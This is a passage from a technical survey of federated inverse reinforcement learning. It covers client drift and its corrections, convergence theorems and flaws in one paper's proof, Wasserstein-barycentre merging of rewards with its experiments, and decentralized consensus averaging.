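The second condition still offers some protection. When the reward is linear, the expert's feature totals enter the gradient only as constants, so they don't affect the curvature. Clients with the same dynamics and starting states therefore have the same curvature at any given reward weights, no matter how much their experts differ. In the earlier two-action example, where one expert picks the better action 73% of the time and the other 88%, averaging after every two steps gives a reward gap about 0.001 above the joint optimum of 1.42. Training each client to completion before averaging raises the error to about 0.08, because the curvature changes as the clients' weights move apart.

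This protection disappears if the clients' dynamics differ, because their policies' feature totals then respond differently to θ. It also disappears with a neural-network reward, whose second derivatives depend on the states and actions in each client's recordings. Jiang and colleagues use such a reward for their simulated robots.

Differences between clients may do less harm on real data sets than in the worst case. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) proposes starting all the clients at the joint optimum and measuring how far their average moves during one round. If the clients' movements cancel, their differences do no harm, even if each client moves a long way. The average movement was close to zero on several data sets, but in the one-dimensional example with ten steps of size 0.1, the average falls from 0.833 to 0.645.

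### Correcting the drift

*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced an early correction, FedProx, which adds a *proximal term* to each client's loss. This term penalizes the squared distance from the parameters that the server sent out. If the two clients above train to completion in every round, a penalty of $\tfrac{5}{2}(\theta - \theta_{\text{server}})^2$ moves the final value from 0.5 to 0.75. Making the penalty ten times stronger moves it to 0.823, but covering 99% of the distance to that value then takes about 80 rounds. The penalty works much like a smaller step size, with a similar trade-off. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) proves that, even with the best choice of penalty, FedProx has the same convergence rate as federated averaging and saves no further communication.

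SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy and colleagues published in 2020, instead changes the direction of each client's steps. Each client adds a correction, called a *control variate*, to its gradients to offset an estimate of how they differ from the average. The ideal correction is minus the client's gradient at the joint optimum. For the two clients above, the ideal corrections are −0.833 and +0.833. They move the minimum of both losses to 0.833, so the clients can take any number of local steps.

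Nobody knows the ideal corrections in advance, so the clients learn them. After each round, a client compares its final parameters with the server's average. If they are below the average, the client adjusts its correction to push them up in the next round. With ten local steps of size 0.1, the server's value goes from 0 to 0.50, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.81, and continues towards 0.833.

For strongly convex losses, SCAFFOLD reduces the number of rounds needed for an error of ε from order $1/\epsilon$ to order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of gradients each client must compute also falls in proportion to the number of clients, up to a limit. The paper also finds that noisy gradients leave SCAFFOLD with a small bias, which adding clients does not reduce.

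Federated averaging has the same noise bias, even when all clients are identical. Mangold and colleagues' earlier paper on federated averaging uses Richardson–Romberg extrapolation to remove most of both biases. The clients train at two step sizes, one twice the other, and the server extrapolates to a step size of zero. In the one-dimensional example with ten local steps, step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02 give 0.8076 and 0.7807. Extrapolating gives $2 \times 0.8076 - 0.7807 = 0.8345$, an error of about 0.001.

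These corrections have worked less well with neural networks. *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which SCAFFOLD did worse than its theory predicts, and notes that practitioners still prefer federated averaging. The paper links SCAFFOLD's weaker results to the *edge of stability*, a regime common in deep learning where the step size is about as large as the curvature of the loss allows. F-ML-IRL uses plain averaging.

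### How many local steps are worthwhile?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, gave an early guarantee for clients whose data differ and who may not all take part in every round. They measure the difference between clients by

$$\Gamma = f^* - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N f_i^*$$

(with equal weights), where $f^*$ is the lowest value of the average loss and $f_i^*$ is the lowest value of client $i$'s own loss. Γ is therefore the average extra loss clients incur by sharing one θ. It is 0.208 in the one-dimensional example and 0.018 per choice in the two-action example.

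For strongly convex losses and shrinking step sizes, Li and colleagues prove that the error after $M$ rounds of $T$ steps is at most proportional to $1/(MT)$. The constant contains a multiple of Γ and the term $8(T-1)^2G^2$, where $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradients. That term is 150 times larger at $T = 50$ than at $T = 5$. It remains even if the clients are identical, so the bound overstates the error that local steps cause. They also prove that the step size has to shrink, by constructing a regression problem in which a fixed step size α leaves an error of order $\alpha(T-1)$ or more.

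*On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure Γ but does not require convex losses or limit how much the clients' gradients differ. It proves that federated averaging approaches a stationary point, and that the leading error term shrinks as more clients take part in each round. This result is closer to what federated IRL needs, because neural-network rewards are not convex. However, it assumes that gradients are right on average, and an IRL client's gradients are biased whenever its policy lags behind its reward.

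Convergence alone does not make local steps worthwhile. The natural alternative is *mini-batch* training, in which every client computes $T$ gradients at the server's current θ and the server takes one step along their average. It needs the same amount of computing and communication and has no drift. For convex losses, Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, prove that the error of federated averaging is at most of order

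$$\frac{hB^2}{TM} + \frac{(h\delta^2)^{1/3}B^2}{M^{2/3}} + \frac{(h\zeta^2B^4)^{1/3}}{M^{2/3}}$$

plus terms for noise in the gradients. Here $h$ is the largest curvature, $B$ is a limit on the distance from the starting point to the optimum, δ measures how much the clients' curvatures differ, and ζ measures the size of their gradients at the joint optimum. Mini-batch training has an error of order $hB^2/M$ plus noise. Local steps divide that term by $T$ but add the two terms for differences between clients, which more local steps do not reduce.

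By this bound, local steps are better if the noise is low, δ is below about $h/\sqrt{M}$ and ζ is below about $hB/\sqrt{M}$. For 200 rounds, ignoring constants, δ must be less than roughly 7% of $h$ and ζ less than roughly 7% of $hB$. Patel and colleagues prove lower bounds that match in most regimes, so the bound cannot be improved much for convex losses in general. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) had already proved a similar advantage for strongly convex losses.

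When clients share the same dynamics, linear-reward IRL has $\delta = 0$, so only ζ matters. It may do better than the bound suggests, because its likelihood doesn't have the sudden jump in curvature found in the example used to prove the lower bound for ζ.

*Local SGD and Federated Averaging Through the Lens of Time Complexity* (2025) counts both computing and communication time, and finds federated averaging strictly worse than choosing the better of mini-batch training and letting one machine do all the work. Using one machine only makes sense if one client's data represent everybody's. Clients in federated IRL usually lack such data, so the comparison with mini-batch training matters more for them.

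### When the policy is also changing

None of these results covers clients that are also learning a policy, as IRL clients must. Mangold, Berthier and Moulines study federated SARSA, a reinforcement-learning method that resembles the policy half of F-ML-IRL. Each client estimates the Q-values of the current policy from its own experience, the server averages the estimates, and the next policy favours actions with higher averaged Q-values. Unlike in F-ML-IRL, the clients receive rewards from their environments instead of inferring them.

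*Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) allows both the dynamics and the rewards to differ across clients. It proves that training converges to a single solution, up to a drift error that shrinks with the step size and vanishes with one local step per round. This error also vanishes if the clients share the same dynamics, even when their rewards differ. Similarly, with ordinary losses, drift requires the clients to differ in curvature as well as in optima. The leading noise term is inversely proportional to the number of clients.

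Each client's experience counts most in the states it visits most, so the solution differs from that of the "imaginary environment" described by Jin and colleagues. In a test with two random environments of 10 states and 3 actions, the learned values approached the predicted solution and remained far from the imaginary environment's. The drift error was small at 100 local steps per round and large at 10,000.

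A well-defined solution may not be useful. In the corridor and sloping buildings, for example, a policy that chooses by coin toss visits both places equally often, so weighting by visits changes nothing and the shared policy remains useless.

The guarantee also requires the policy to depend only very weakly on the Q-values. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the constants in the proof require the multiplier on the Q-values to be below 0.005, whereas a soft-optimal policy uses 1. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) covers policies with an entropy bonus and gives the first guarantee that training a shared policy across differing environments reaches the global optimum. It leaves open how to correct the drift bias.

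Federated methods also exist for general bi-level problems. *Federated stochastic bilevel optimization with fully first-order gradients* (2026) gives one that needs on the order of $\kappa^{10}/(N\epsilon^5)$ iterations to reach a precision of ε with N clients. Doubling the number of clients halves the iterations needed, but halving ε multiplies them by 32. The condition number κ measures how unevenly curved the lower-level problem is, and its tenth power can make the guarantee very weak. *Smoothed Gradient Method for Nonconvex Federated Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reduces the power to 7.5.

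This second method also drops the usual requirement that the lower-level problem be strongly convex. It instead assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only if the loss is close to its minimum. This suits reinforcement learning better, because its objective is not convex in the policy's parameters. Applying the theorem to IRL would still require proving that the search for a soft-optimal policy satisfies the condition.

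### The theorem for F-ML-IRL

Jiang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for F-ML-IRL. They assume that all clients have the same dynamics and that, under any policy, the probabilities of being in each state converge at a geometric rate. They also assume that the gradient of the reward with respect to θ is bounded and does not change abruptly. The clients compute Q-values exactly, and the step size for the reward shrinks as $\alpha_0/(mT+k)^\sigma$, where $m$ is the round, $k$ is the local step and σ is between 0 and 1.

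Let $\pi_m$ be the server's policy after round $m$, and let $\pi_{\theta_{i,m}}$ be the soft-optimal policy for client $i$'s reward just before the averaging. The theorem has one bound for the policy and one for the reward:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\log \pi_m - \log \pi_{\theta_{i,m}}\big\|_\infty = O\big(M^{-1}\gamma^{T-1}\big) + O\big(M^{-\sigma}T^{1-\sigma}\big)$$

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla L(\theta_m)\big\|^2 = O\big(M^{-1}\big) + O\big(M^{-\sigma}T^{-\sigma}\big) + O\big(M^{-1-\sigma}T^{1-\sigma}\big)$$

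The first bound limits the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the policy and the optimal policy for the current reward. The second limits the gradient of the joint likelihood. Both go to zero as the number of rounds grows, so the reward approaches a stationary point of the likelihood and the policy approaches the optimal one for that reward.

For σ = 0.5 the leading policy term is $\sqrt{T/M}$. If each client is limited to 1,000 steps in total, this term is 0.16 with 200 rounds of 5 steps and 1.58 with 20 rounds of 50 steps, ignoring constants. This agrees with the experiment on Ant, where fewer local steps generally gave better results.

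The proof of the policy bound has three parts.

1. The gap between two soft policies, measured in log-probabilities, is at most twice the gap between the Q-values they come from. It is therefore enough to control the Q-values.
2. During local training, each policy improvement multiplies the existing error in the Q-values by at most γ. Each reward update then adds a new error of order α, because the target has moved.
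3. Averaging mixes Q-values from clients whose rewards have separated since the last round. Bounded gradients limit this separation to order αT, and so limit the error that averaging adds.

The argument for the reward bound is that each round should raise the joint log-likelihood by roughly $\alpha T\|\nabla L\|^2$, minus losses from the lagging policy and the drift. The log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so the gradient cannot stay large forever.

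### Following the step size through the proof

The printed proof does not fully support these bounds. The lemma that tracks the Q-values from one averaging to the next and the inequalities that add up the rounds both omit the step size α from the error term. As written, they imply that every round adds the same constant error, so the average error never shrinks. Restoring α makes each round's error of order αT. Because α shrinks as $(mT)^{-\sigma}$, the average over $M$ rounds is then of order $M^{-\sigma}T^{1-\sigma}$, as the theorem states.

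The reward bound has a related problem. Near the end of the proof, Jiang and colleagues divide the total gain in likelihood by $\alpha TM$ and record the result as $O(M^{-1})$, which would be right if α were constant. With a step size of order $(MT)^{-\sigma}$, it is $O((MT)^{\sigma-1})$. Zeng and colleagues' bound for a single client contains the corresponding term. Jiang and colleagues also divide the remaining errors by $M$ once too often. With both corrections, and if the rest of the argument holds, the leading terms of the reward bound are

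$$O\big((MT)^{\sigma-1}\big) + O\big(M^{-\sigma}T^{1-\sigma}\big)$$

At σ = 0.5 the bound still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$ for a fixed number of local steps, but for 200 rounds with $T = 5$ its largest term is 0.16, compared with 0.03 in the printed version. The missing term matters more when σ is close to 1. The steps would then shrink so quickly that the reward would hardly change, yet the printed bounds make that choice look best.

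A third mistake is harder to fix. One lemma bounds the change in Q-values by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the change in the log-policy, but the proof later uses the inverse, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. At γ = 0.99, the first factor is 99 and the second is 0.01. With the correct factor, under the same argument, a round can multiply the old error by as much as $2\gamma^{T-1}/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.99, this is below 1 only with more than 500 local steps per round, while the experiments used 5. The lemma's bound is also too small, because a change of policy also changes how often the agent takes each action, and the effect on the Q-values grows with the size of the rewards.

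F-ML-IRL may still converge. If the reward steps are small and $T$ is fixed, the clients' reward estimates stay close together within a round, and their average should behave much like a single learner, for which Zeng and colleagues have a convergence proof. Repairing the proof this way seems likely to work, but the result might depend on $T$ differently.

### What the theorem leaves out

Neither bound includes a measure of how much the clients differ, such as Γ or ζ. Part of the reason is another mistake in the proof, which compares each client's gradient with the gradient of the joint likelihood as though both estimated the same quantity. Averaging the clients' gradients before the comparison avoids this mistake. Even then, the proof bounds drift using only the largest possible gradient, so the guarantee is the same for identical clients as for clients with nothing in common.

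The number of clients does not appear in the bounds either, so they give no reason to expect thirty clients to learn faster or more accurately than one. The results for federated SARSA and for general bi-level problems do include such a gain. The theorem does not cover clients with different dynamics. Strictly speaking, it does not cover the simulated robots either, because some of the constants grow with the number of states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles.

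Finally, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which for a neural-network reward may be far from the best fit. Even the best fit can be useless, because the proof doesn't require the experts to share a reward. Suppose one expert picks the first of two actions 73% of the time and another picks the second 73% of the time. The joint likelihood is highest when both actions have the same reward. Federated averaging would converge to that reward, and the resulting robot would pick each action half the time.

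## Can clients learn rewards separately and merge them afterwards?

Joint training requires the clients to stay in contact for many rounds. It would be simpler for each client to fit a reward alone and send it once to the server for merging. Separately fitted rewards may be incompatible even when the experts have the same aim, because each can contain shaping terms that are harmless only in that client's building. Limiting the rewards to a short list of features makes this less likely, but the server must still decide how to combine the clients' weights. It could simply average them. Millard and Baheri propose a different kind of average, called a Wasserstein barycentre. They claim in their abstract to prove that it gives "a more faithful global reward estimate than conventional parameter averaging".

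### From the clients' weights to a merged reward

The procedure has five steps.

1. Each client runs maximum-entropy IRL on its own demonstrations and sends its weights $\theta_i$ to the server.
2. The server computes every client's reward, $r_i(x) = \theta_i^\top \phi(x)$, at each point $x$ of a shared grid of $n$ state-action pairs.
3. It adds a constant σ that makes all the values positive, then divides by their total. Each client's reward becomes a probability distribution over the grid:

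$$p_i(x) = \frac{r_i(x) + \sigma}{\sum_y \big(r_i(y) + \sigma\big)}$$

4. It computes the barycentre $\bar p$ of these distributions.
5. It multiplies $\bar p$ by a total $Z$ and subtracts σ, which gives a reward $\bar r$ again. A least-squares fit then finds the weights θ that come closest to reproducing $\bar r$ on the grid.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, averaging the clients' weights gives the same result as averaging their rewards at every grid point. The barycentre differs from this only in steps 3 to 5, which introduce some new choices. A feature such as the distance to the nearest obstacle depends on the floor plan, so the server needs a test environment to evaluate it in. Millard and Baheri assume the server has one that resembles the clients' environments. Unlike averaged weights, the barycentre's weights can depend on which environment the server uses.

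Step 3 also makes the result sensitive to constants that should not matter. With σ = 1, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. Adding 5 to all three rewards would not change the expert's behaviour, but it would change the probabilities to 32%, 32% and 37%. The client's preference for the third point would then have much less effect on the merged reward.

### Averaging by moving

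*Optimal transport* measures how different two distributions are by the least effort needed to turn one into the other. A transport plan $\gamma(x,y)$ specifies how much probability to move from each point $x$ to each point $y$. If moving it a distance $d$ costs $d^2$ per unit, the squared *Wasserstein distance* is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_2^2(p,q) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{x,y} d(x,y)^2\, \gamma(x,y)$$

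The *Wasserstein barycentre* is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the clients' distributions:

$$\bar p = \arg\min_p \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N W_2^2(p, p_i)$$

Suppose two clients have fitted rewards for positions along a 10-metre corridor, one with a single peak at the 2-metre mark and the other with a single peak at the 8-metre mark. If we ignore the constant σ for now, each client's distribution is concentrated at one point. The plain mean has two peaks of half the height, one at each mark. Turning it into either client's distribution moves half the probability 6 metres, so the mean squared distance moved is ½ × 36 = 18. A single peak at the 5-metre mark is closer to both clients, because all the probability moves 3 metres and the mean squared distance is 9. No other distribution has a lower average of this quantity over the two clients, so this one is the barycentre.

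For any distributions on a line, each percentile of the barycentre is the average of the inputs' values at that percentile (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*). For example, its median is the average of the inputs' medians.

### When is a peak in the middle the right answer?

Epidemiologists face the same choice when they combine forecasts. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare averaging probabilities with averaging percentiles, which gives the barycentre in one dimension. They recommend averaging percentiles if the forecasts are noisy estimates of one distribution, and averaging probabilities if they describe real alternatives.

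One test used percentile averaging and plain averaging to combine four models' forecasts of a simulated outbreak. When two models assumed that immunity wanes and two assumed that it lasts, percentile averaging produced a peak at 1,000 to 1,500 total cases, although the models gave most of their probability to 500 to 1,000 cases or to 1,500 to 2,000. Plain averaging scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. Waning immunity made little difference to the number of cases in the peak week, where the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. When the true rate was the mean of those estimates, percentile averaging scored better 71% of the time.

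The same distinction applies to rewards. Suppose three operators all like the robot to stop about 1.2 metres from a desk, but limited recordings put the fitted peaks at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres. The barycentre's single peak at 1.2 metres is then what we want. Now suppose two operators want to keep a doorway clear, and one always parks the robot to the left of it while the other always parks to the right. Both places are equally good, but the barycentre would put the highest reward in the doorway itself. The plain mean would correctly reward both sides.

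A barycentre can create a false peak even when each client has found both real ones. Suppose the true reward is the same at 2 metres and at 8 metres, but one client overestimates the first and the other overestimates the second, so that their distributions are 75% to 25% and 25% to 75%. The plain mean is 50% to 50%, which is correct. The barycentre puts 25% at each of the two places and the remaining 50% at 5 metres, where neither client found any reward.

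In both cases, the operators agree about what they want. A later section discusses the further questions that arise when operators disagree and their rewards are combined as a compromise.

The constant σ spreads some probability over the whole grid, which can stop the barycentre from behaving as intended. In the earlier example with one peak per client, suppose σ gives every metre of the corridor 1 unit of background. If each peak holds 20 units, the barycentre still has a peak in the middle, with 14 units, and the background doubles between the 2-metre and 8-metre marks. If each peak holds only 4 units, the middle peak disappears and the background doubles from 2 to 4 metres and from 6 to 8, so the barycentre looks more like a blurred version of the plain mean. The result therefore depends on the size of σ, but Millard and Baheri do not include it in their list of settings.

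### The error bound

Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the total absolute error of client $i$'s reward, summed over the grid, and let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the average of these errors across clients. Write $D$ for the largest distance between two grid points and δ for the smallest. Write $Z^*$ for the total of the true reward $r^*$ after adding σ at every point, and $Z_{\min}$ for the smallest such total among the true reward and the clients' rewards. Millard and Baheri prove that

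$$\|\bar r - r^*\|_2 \le \frac{2\sqrt2\, D\, Z^*}{\delta \sqrt{Z_{\min}}}\, \sqrt{\bar\varepsilon}$$

The proof uses the fact that $\bar p$ is at least as close to the clients' distributions, on average, as the true distribution is. So if the clients' distributions are all close to the true one, $\bar p$ must be close to it too.

This shows that merging is stable, but it doesn't show that the barycentre is better than plain averaging. By the triangle inequality, the error of an average is at most the average of the errors:

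$$\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i - r^*\Big\|_2 \le \bar\varepsilon$$

For small errors the second bound is much smaller, because the square root of a small number is larger than the number itself. On a 5 × 5 grid with one reward per square, neighbouring squares one unit apart, and rewards that average 1 after adding σ, $Z^* = 25$ and $D/\delta$ is about 5.7. The factor in front of the square root is then 80 if the clients' totals are also 25. With $\bar\varepsilon = 1$, the plain average is within 1 of the true reward, while the barycentre is guaranteed only to be within 80. The guarantee for the barycentre adds no information, because two distributions on the grid, each multiplied by 25, can never be more than 35.4 apart.

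The barycentre's bound becomes smaller than the bound for plain averaging if the clients' errors are large enough. But it is then more than $8Z^*$, and the barycentre's error can never exceed $\sqrt2\,Z^*$, whatever the clients send. So the theorem never gives an informative guarantee that improves on the one for plain averaging.

The square root itself is avoidable. The last step of the proof bounds the difference between two distributions by a multiple of $W_2$, but the same reasoning also gives a bound in terms of $W_2^2$. Using that instead leads to

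$$\|\bar r - r^*\|_2 \le 4\sqrt2\,\Big(\frac{D}{\delta}\Big)^2 \frac{Z^*}{Z_{\min}}\;\bar\varepsilon$$

which shrinks in proportion to the clients' errors, as the bound for plain averaging does. The factor in front is about 181 in the example and can never be less than 5.7, compared with 1 for plain averaging.

In any case, comparing two upper bounds could not show which method is better, because the actual errors may be far below the bounds. Proving that the other method is better would require identifying a class of problems on which plain averaging does worse. The corridor examples suggest that such a class would involve slightly misplaced peaks.

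The theorem also sets $Z$ in step 5 to $Z^*$, the total of the true reward, which is unknown and which plain averaging does not require. A wrong $Z$ may not matter much for choosing actions, since it only rescales the merged reward and adds a constant. However, unless the features can represent a constant, the least-squares fit can change the relative weights to accommodate it.

A second theorem bounds the loss of performance caused by errors in the reward. If a reward is wrong by at most $e$ at every grid point, its optimal policy has a discounted return within $2e/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible. This bound holds however the server obtained the reward, so the averaged reward again has the stronger guarantee. Millard and Baheri nevertheless write that their guarantee explains their experimental gains.

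### Can one bad client spoil the result?

The first bound depends only on the average of the clients' errors. Millard and Baheri conclude that a single weak client therefore cannot dominate, but one very large error can make the average large. If nine clients' rewards peak at 2 metres and a tenth's peaks at 9, the barycentre peaks at 2.7, where no client's reward peaks.

Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, note that barycentres may be sensitive to outliers and study an alternative, the *Wasserstein median*, which minimises the average distance instead of the average squared distance. In the example, the median stays at 2 metres. They prove that moving it arbitrarily far requires corrupting about half of the inputs. Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Robust Wasserstein barycenter*, keep the barycentre but cap the distance, so that a far-away outlier affects the result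 no more than a moderately distant one.

After step 3 every distribution sums to 1, so a client whose rewards are a hundred times too large cannot dominate the others, though it could in a plain average of weights. But a server could get the same protection by rescaling the rewards in the same way and then taking the plain mean. Millard and Baheri do not test this combination, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of transport.

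### Grid worlds

In the main experiment, robots had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The reward had two features, the distance to the goal and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Millard and Baheri measured the percentage of successful runs in the clients' own environments and in new ones:

| Grid | Clients | Own reward, known environments | Mean, known | Barycentre, known | Mean, new | Barycentre, new |
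|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 84.2 ± 12.6 | 85.1 ± 11.9 | 90.5 ± 9.8 | 78.4 ± 7.3 | 82.6 ± 8.1 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 80.9 ± 13.9 | 81.6 ± 14.2 | 89.1 ± 10.7 | 76.1 ± 8.0 | 80.3 ± 9.9 |
| 20 × 20 | 20 | 73.7 ± 14.0 | 73.5 ± 14.5 | 76.4 ± 13.4 | 75.3 ± 23.0 | 81.4 ± 19.0 |

The barycentre scored 3 to 8 points higher than the mean in all six comparisons, but each gain is smaller than the spreads. If the spreads are across environments of varying difficulty, the gains could still be reliable, because both methods faced the same environments. Checking this would require the spread of the difference between the two methods, which Millard and Baheri don't report. The 20 × 20 grid, where they write that the gains were largest, had the largest gain in new environments but the smallest of the three in known ones. Grid size and the number of clients changed together, so the table can't show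 which mattered.

Averaging the weights changed the success rate by only −0.2 to +0.9 points compared with clients using their own rewards. Unmerged rewards have no results in new environments, so it is unclear whether either kind of merging helped there.

With only two features, the best policy depends on the ratio of the two weights and their signs. The barycentre corrected the sign of the weight that had made obstacles attractive for some clients. A much simpler method, such as taking the median of the clients' ratios, could plausibly have done this too. Joint training would also have needed little communication, since each client would have sent only two numbers per round. Millard and Baheri compare the barycentre with a single averaging at the end, but not with repeated federated averaging, so their results do not show how much accuracy clients lose by communicating only once.

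### Weak clients

To test the claim about weak clients, Millard and Baheri used ten clients on 5 × 5 grids and cut short the training of none, a quarter or half of them. The averages are over three random seeds:

| Weak clients | Mean, known environments | Barycentre, known | Mean, new | Barycentre, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.97 ± 3.10 | 81.97 ± 1.97 | 86.43 ± 1.86 | 88.27 ± 2.21 |
| 25% | 84.43 ± 3.35 | 86.20 ± 3.15 | 84.83 ± 2.76 | 85.50 ± 3.02 |
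| 50% | 80.17 ± 7.94 | 85.27 ± 2.76 | 82.13 ± 0.91 | 85.67 ± 2.73 |

In new environments, making half the clients weak lowered the success rate by 4.3 points for the mean and 2.6 for the barycentre. The barycentre then led by 3.5 points, the only difference in the table that exceeds both spreads. In known environments, the barycentre did better with weak clients than without them, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. The two methods tied there with no weak clients, although the barycentre had led by 5.4 points on grids of the same size in the main experiment.

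This is also an easy test. If clients start from weights near zero, a client that stops training early has small weights that probably point in roughly the right direction, so it has little effect on a plain average. A client trained fully on bad demonstrations would be a harder test.

### Pendulums, carts and landers

Millard and Baheri also tried four standard control tasks, each with six clients whose physical parameters differed slightly. They merged the rewards, trained a new policy on the merged reward and scored that policy on the true reward. This is a stricter test than the joint-training experiments used. On Pendulum and CartPole, the two pole-balancing tasks, the barycentre gave higher returns than averaging. They report the results only as learning curves over ten seeds, without a table of final scores.

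The barycentre's advantage over plain averaging faded on LunarLander and on Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself up. Millard and Baheri report that the barycentre did noticeably worse than averaging with coarse grids, and they attribute this to the grids. Their explanation is plausible for LunarLander, because its grid had five levels for each position and velocity but only one for the craft's tilt, so the server computed every reward at a single angle.

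The explanation is less convincing for Acrobot, because its grid was at least as fine as CartPole's. The Acrobot grid had nine levels for each angle and five for each angular velocity, while the CartPole grid had seven levels for one variable and five for the other three. Another possible cause is the quality of the demonstrations. The Acrobot experts trained for only 5,000 steps, which could be as few as ten episodes, while the CartPole experts trained for 200,000 steps.

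*Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters* (Pereira and Amini, 2025) compares barycentres with plain averaging on CartPole. The clients had poles of different lengths and already knew the reward, and the server repeatedly merged the weights of their Q-networks. The barycentre did better early on, but plain averaging had caught up by about the 450th of 600 episodes, and both methods eventually balanced the pole for the maximum of 500 steps. Each barycentre also took longer to compute than an average. An early lead would matter more to clients that merge only once. However, the result may not carry over to rewards, because these were barycentres of network weights, and positions in a list of weights have no natural distance between them.

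### The cost of the grid

The barycentre solver stores the distance between every pair of grid points, so its memory use grows with the square of $n$. Pendulum's 3,360 points require 11 million distances, and the 10,125 listed for Acrobot require 103 million, or about 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A LunarLander grid with five levels for tilt and rotation, and two for each leg's contact with the ground, would have 187,500 points and need about 280 gigabytes.

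*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes a shortcut that avoids much of this memory use on regular grids where the squared distance is a sum over the separate variables. The solver can process one variable at a time without storing the full table. For the larger LunarLander grid, it would store fewer than 200 numbers instead of 35 billion, apart from the rewards themselves.

The number of grid points is a harder problem, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot with 20 state and action variables, at five levels each, would need about 95 trillion points. *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute* (2021) proves that no general method is efficient in high dimensions unless P = NP. Cheng and Liu avoid a fixed grid by letting the barycentre's points move. This works well when the inputs are concentrated on a few points, but a reward with σ added is spread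 over the whole space because it is positive everywhere.

Millard and Baheri also replace the exact barycentre with a faster approximation that favours spread-out transport plans, but their theorem covers only the exact version. Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort (2020) show in *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters* that this approximation blurs the result, and they offer a correction that is about as fast.

How much the solver blurs the result depends on the units of distance. At Millard and Baheri's setting of 0.5, the solver weights a move of length $d$ by $\exp(-d^2/0.5)$, a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a unit. The blur is mild if neighbouring grid points are one unit apart, but it covers much of the grid if the whole grid is one unit across. Peyré, who rescales distances in roughly this second way to interpolate between images, uses 0.0004. Millard and Baheri do not give their units,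 so some of the smoothness they see in the merged rewards may come from the solver.

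## Can clients agree on a reward without a central server?

Joint training and one-off merging both need a server that every client can reach. Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017), in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*, point out that the server can become a bottleneck as the number of clients grows, and that training stops if the server fails. Low-power devices with short-range radios may not be able to reach a common server. If thirty clients each sent their parameters to all the others, every round would take 870 messages. In *consensus* methods, each client exchanges parameters with only a few neighbours, and agreement spreads through the network.

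### Averaging with the neighbours

Each client $i$ keeps its own copy $\theta_i$ of the reward parameters. In every round, it averages its copy with its neighbours' copies and takes a gradient step on its own data:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\,\theta_j + \alpha\,\nabla l_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that client $i$ gives to client $j$'s copy, which is zero if $i$ does not hear from $j$.

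Suppose three clients stand in a line, so that the left and right clients can each talk only to the middle one. The reward has a single weight θ, and the clients' own data favour the values 0, 3 and 9. Let the gradients be $0-\theta$, $3-\theta$ and $9-\theta$, which puts the joint optimum at the average, 4. The step size is 0.1 and the averaging weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

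| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, each at its own best fit | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| After round 2 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Final values, step size 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Final values, step size 0.01 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

In round 1 the gradients are all zero, so only the averaging changes the clients' values. In round 2, averaging alone would give 2, 4 and 6, but the gradients move each client back towards the value that fits its own data. The left client receives nothing directly from the right one, but its value still rises in round 2 because the middle client's value already includes part of the right client's 9. With a fixed step size, a form of client drift keeps the clients from agreeing exactly, which can again be fixed by shrinking the steps over time.

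The result depends on $W$ being *doubly stochastic*, meaning that its rows and columns all sum to 1. The row sums make each update an average, and the column sums give every client the same total influence. If each client took an equal average of itself and its neighbours, the middle column would sum to 4/3. Averaging without any gradient steps would then settle on 3.86 instead of 4, because the middle client's value would count for 43% of the result.

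The network does not have to be connected in every round, as long as the links that work at least once over some fixed number of rounds together connect all the clients. Suppose the left link works only in odd rounds and the right link only in even rounds, and two clients take the plain average of their values whenever the link between them works. If the clients start again from 0, 3 and 9 and we leave out the gradients, they hold 3.4, 4.3 and 4.3 after four rounds and still converge to 4.

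Averaging can be slow on sparse networks, however. With three clients in a line and a weight of 1/3 on each neighbour, it halves the disagreement in about two rounds. With thirty clients in a line and the same weights, each halving eventually takes about 190 rounds.

### Why learn constraints as well?

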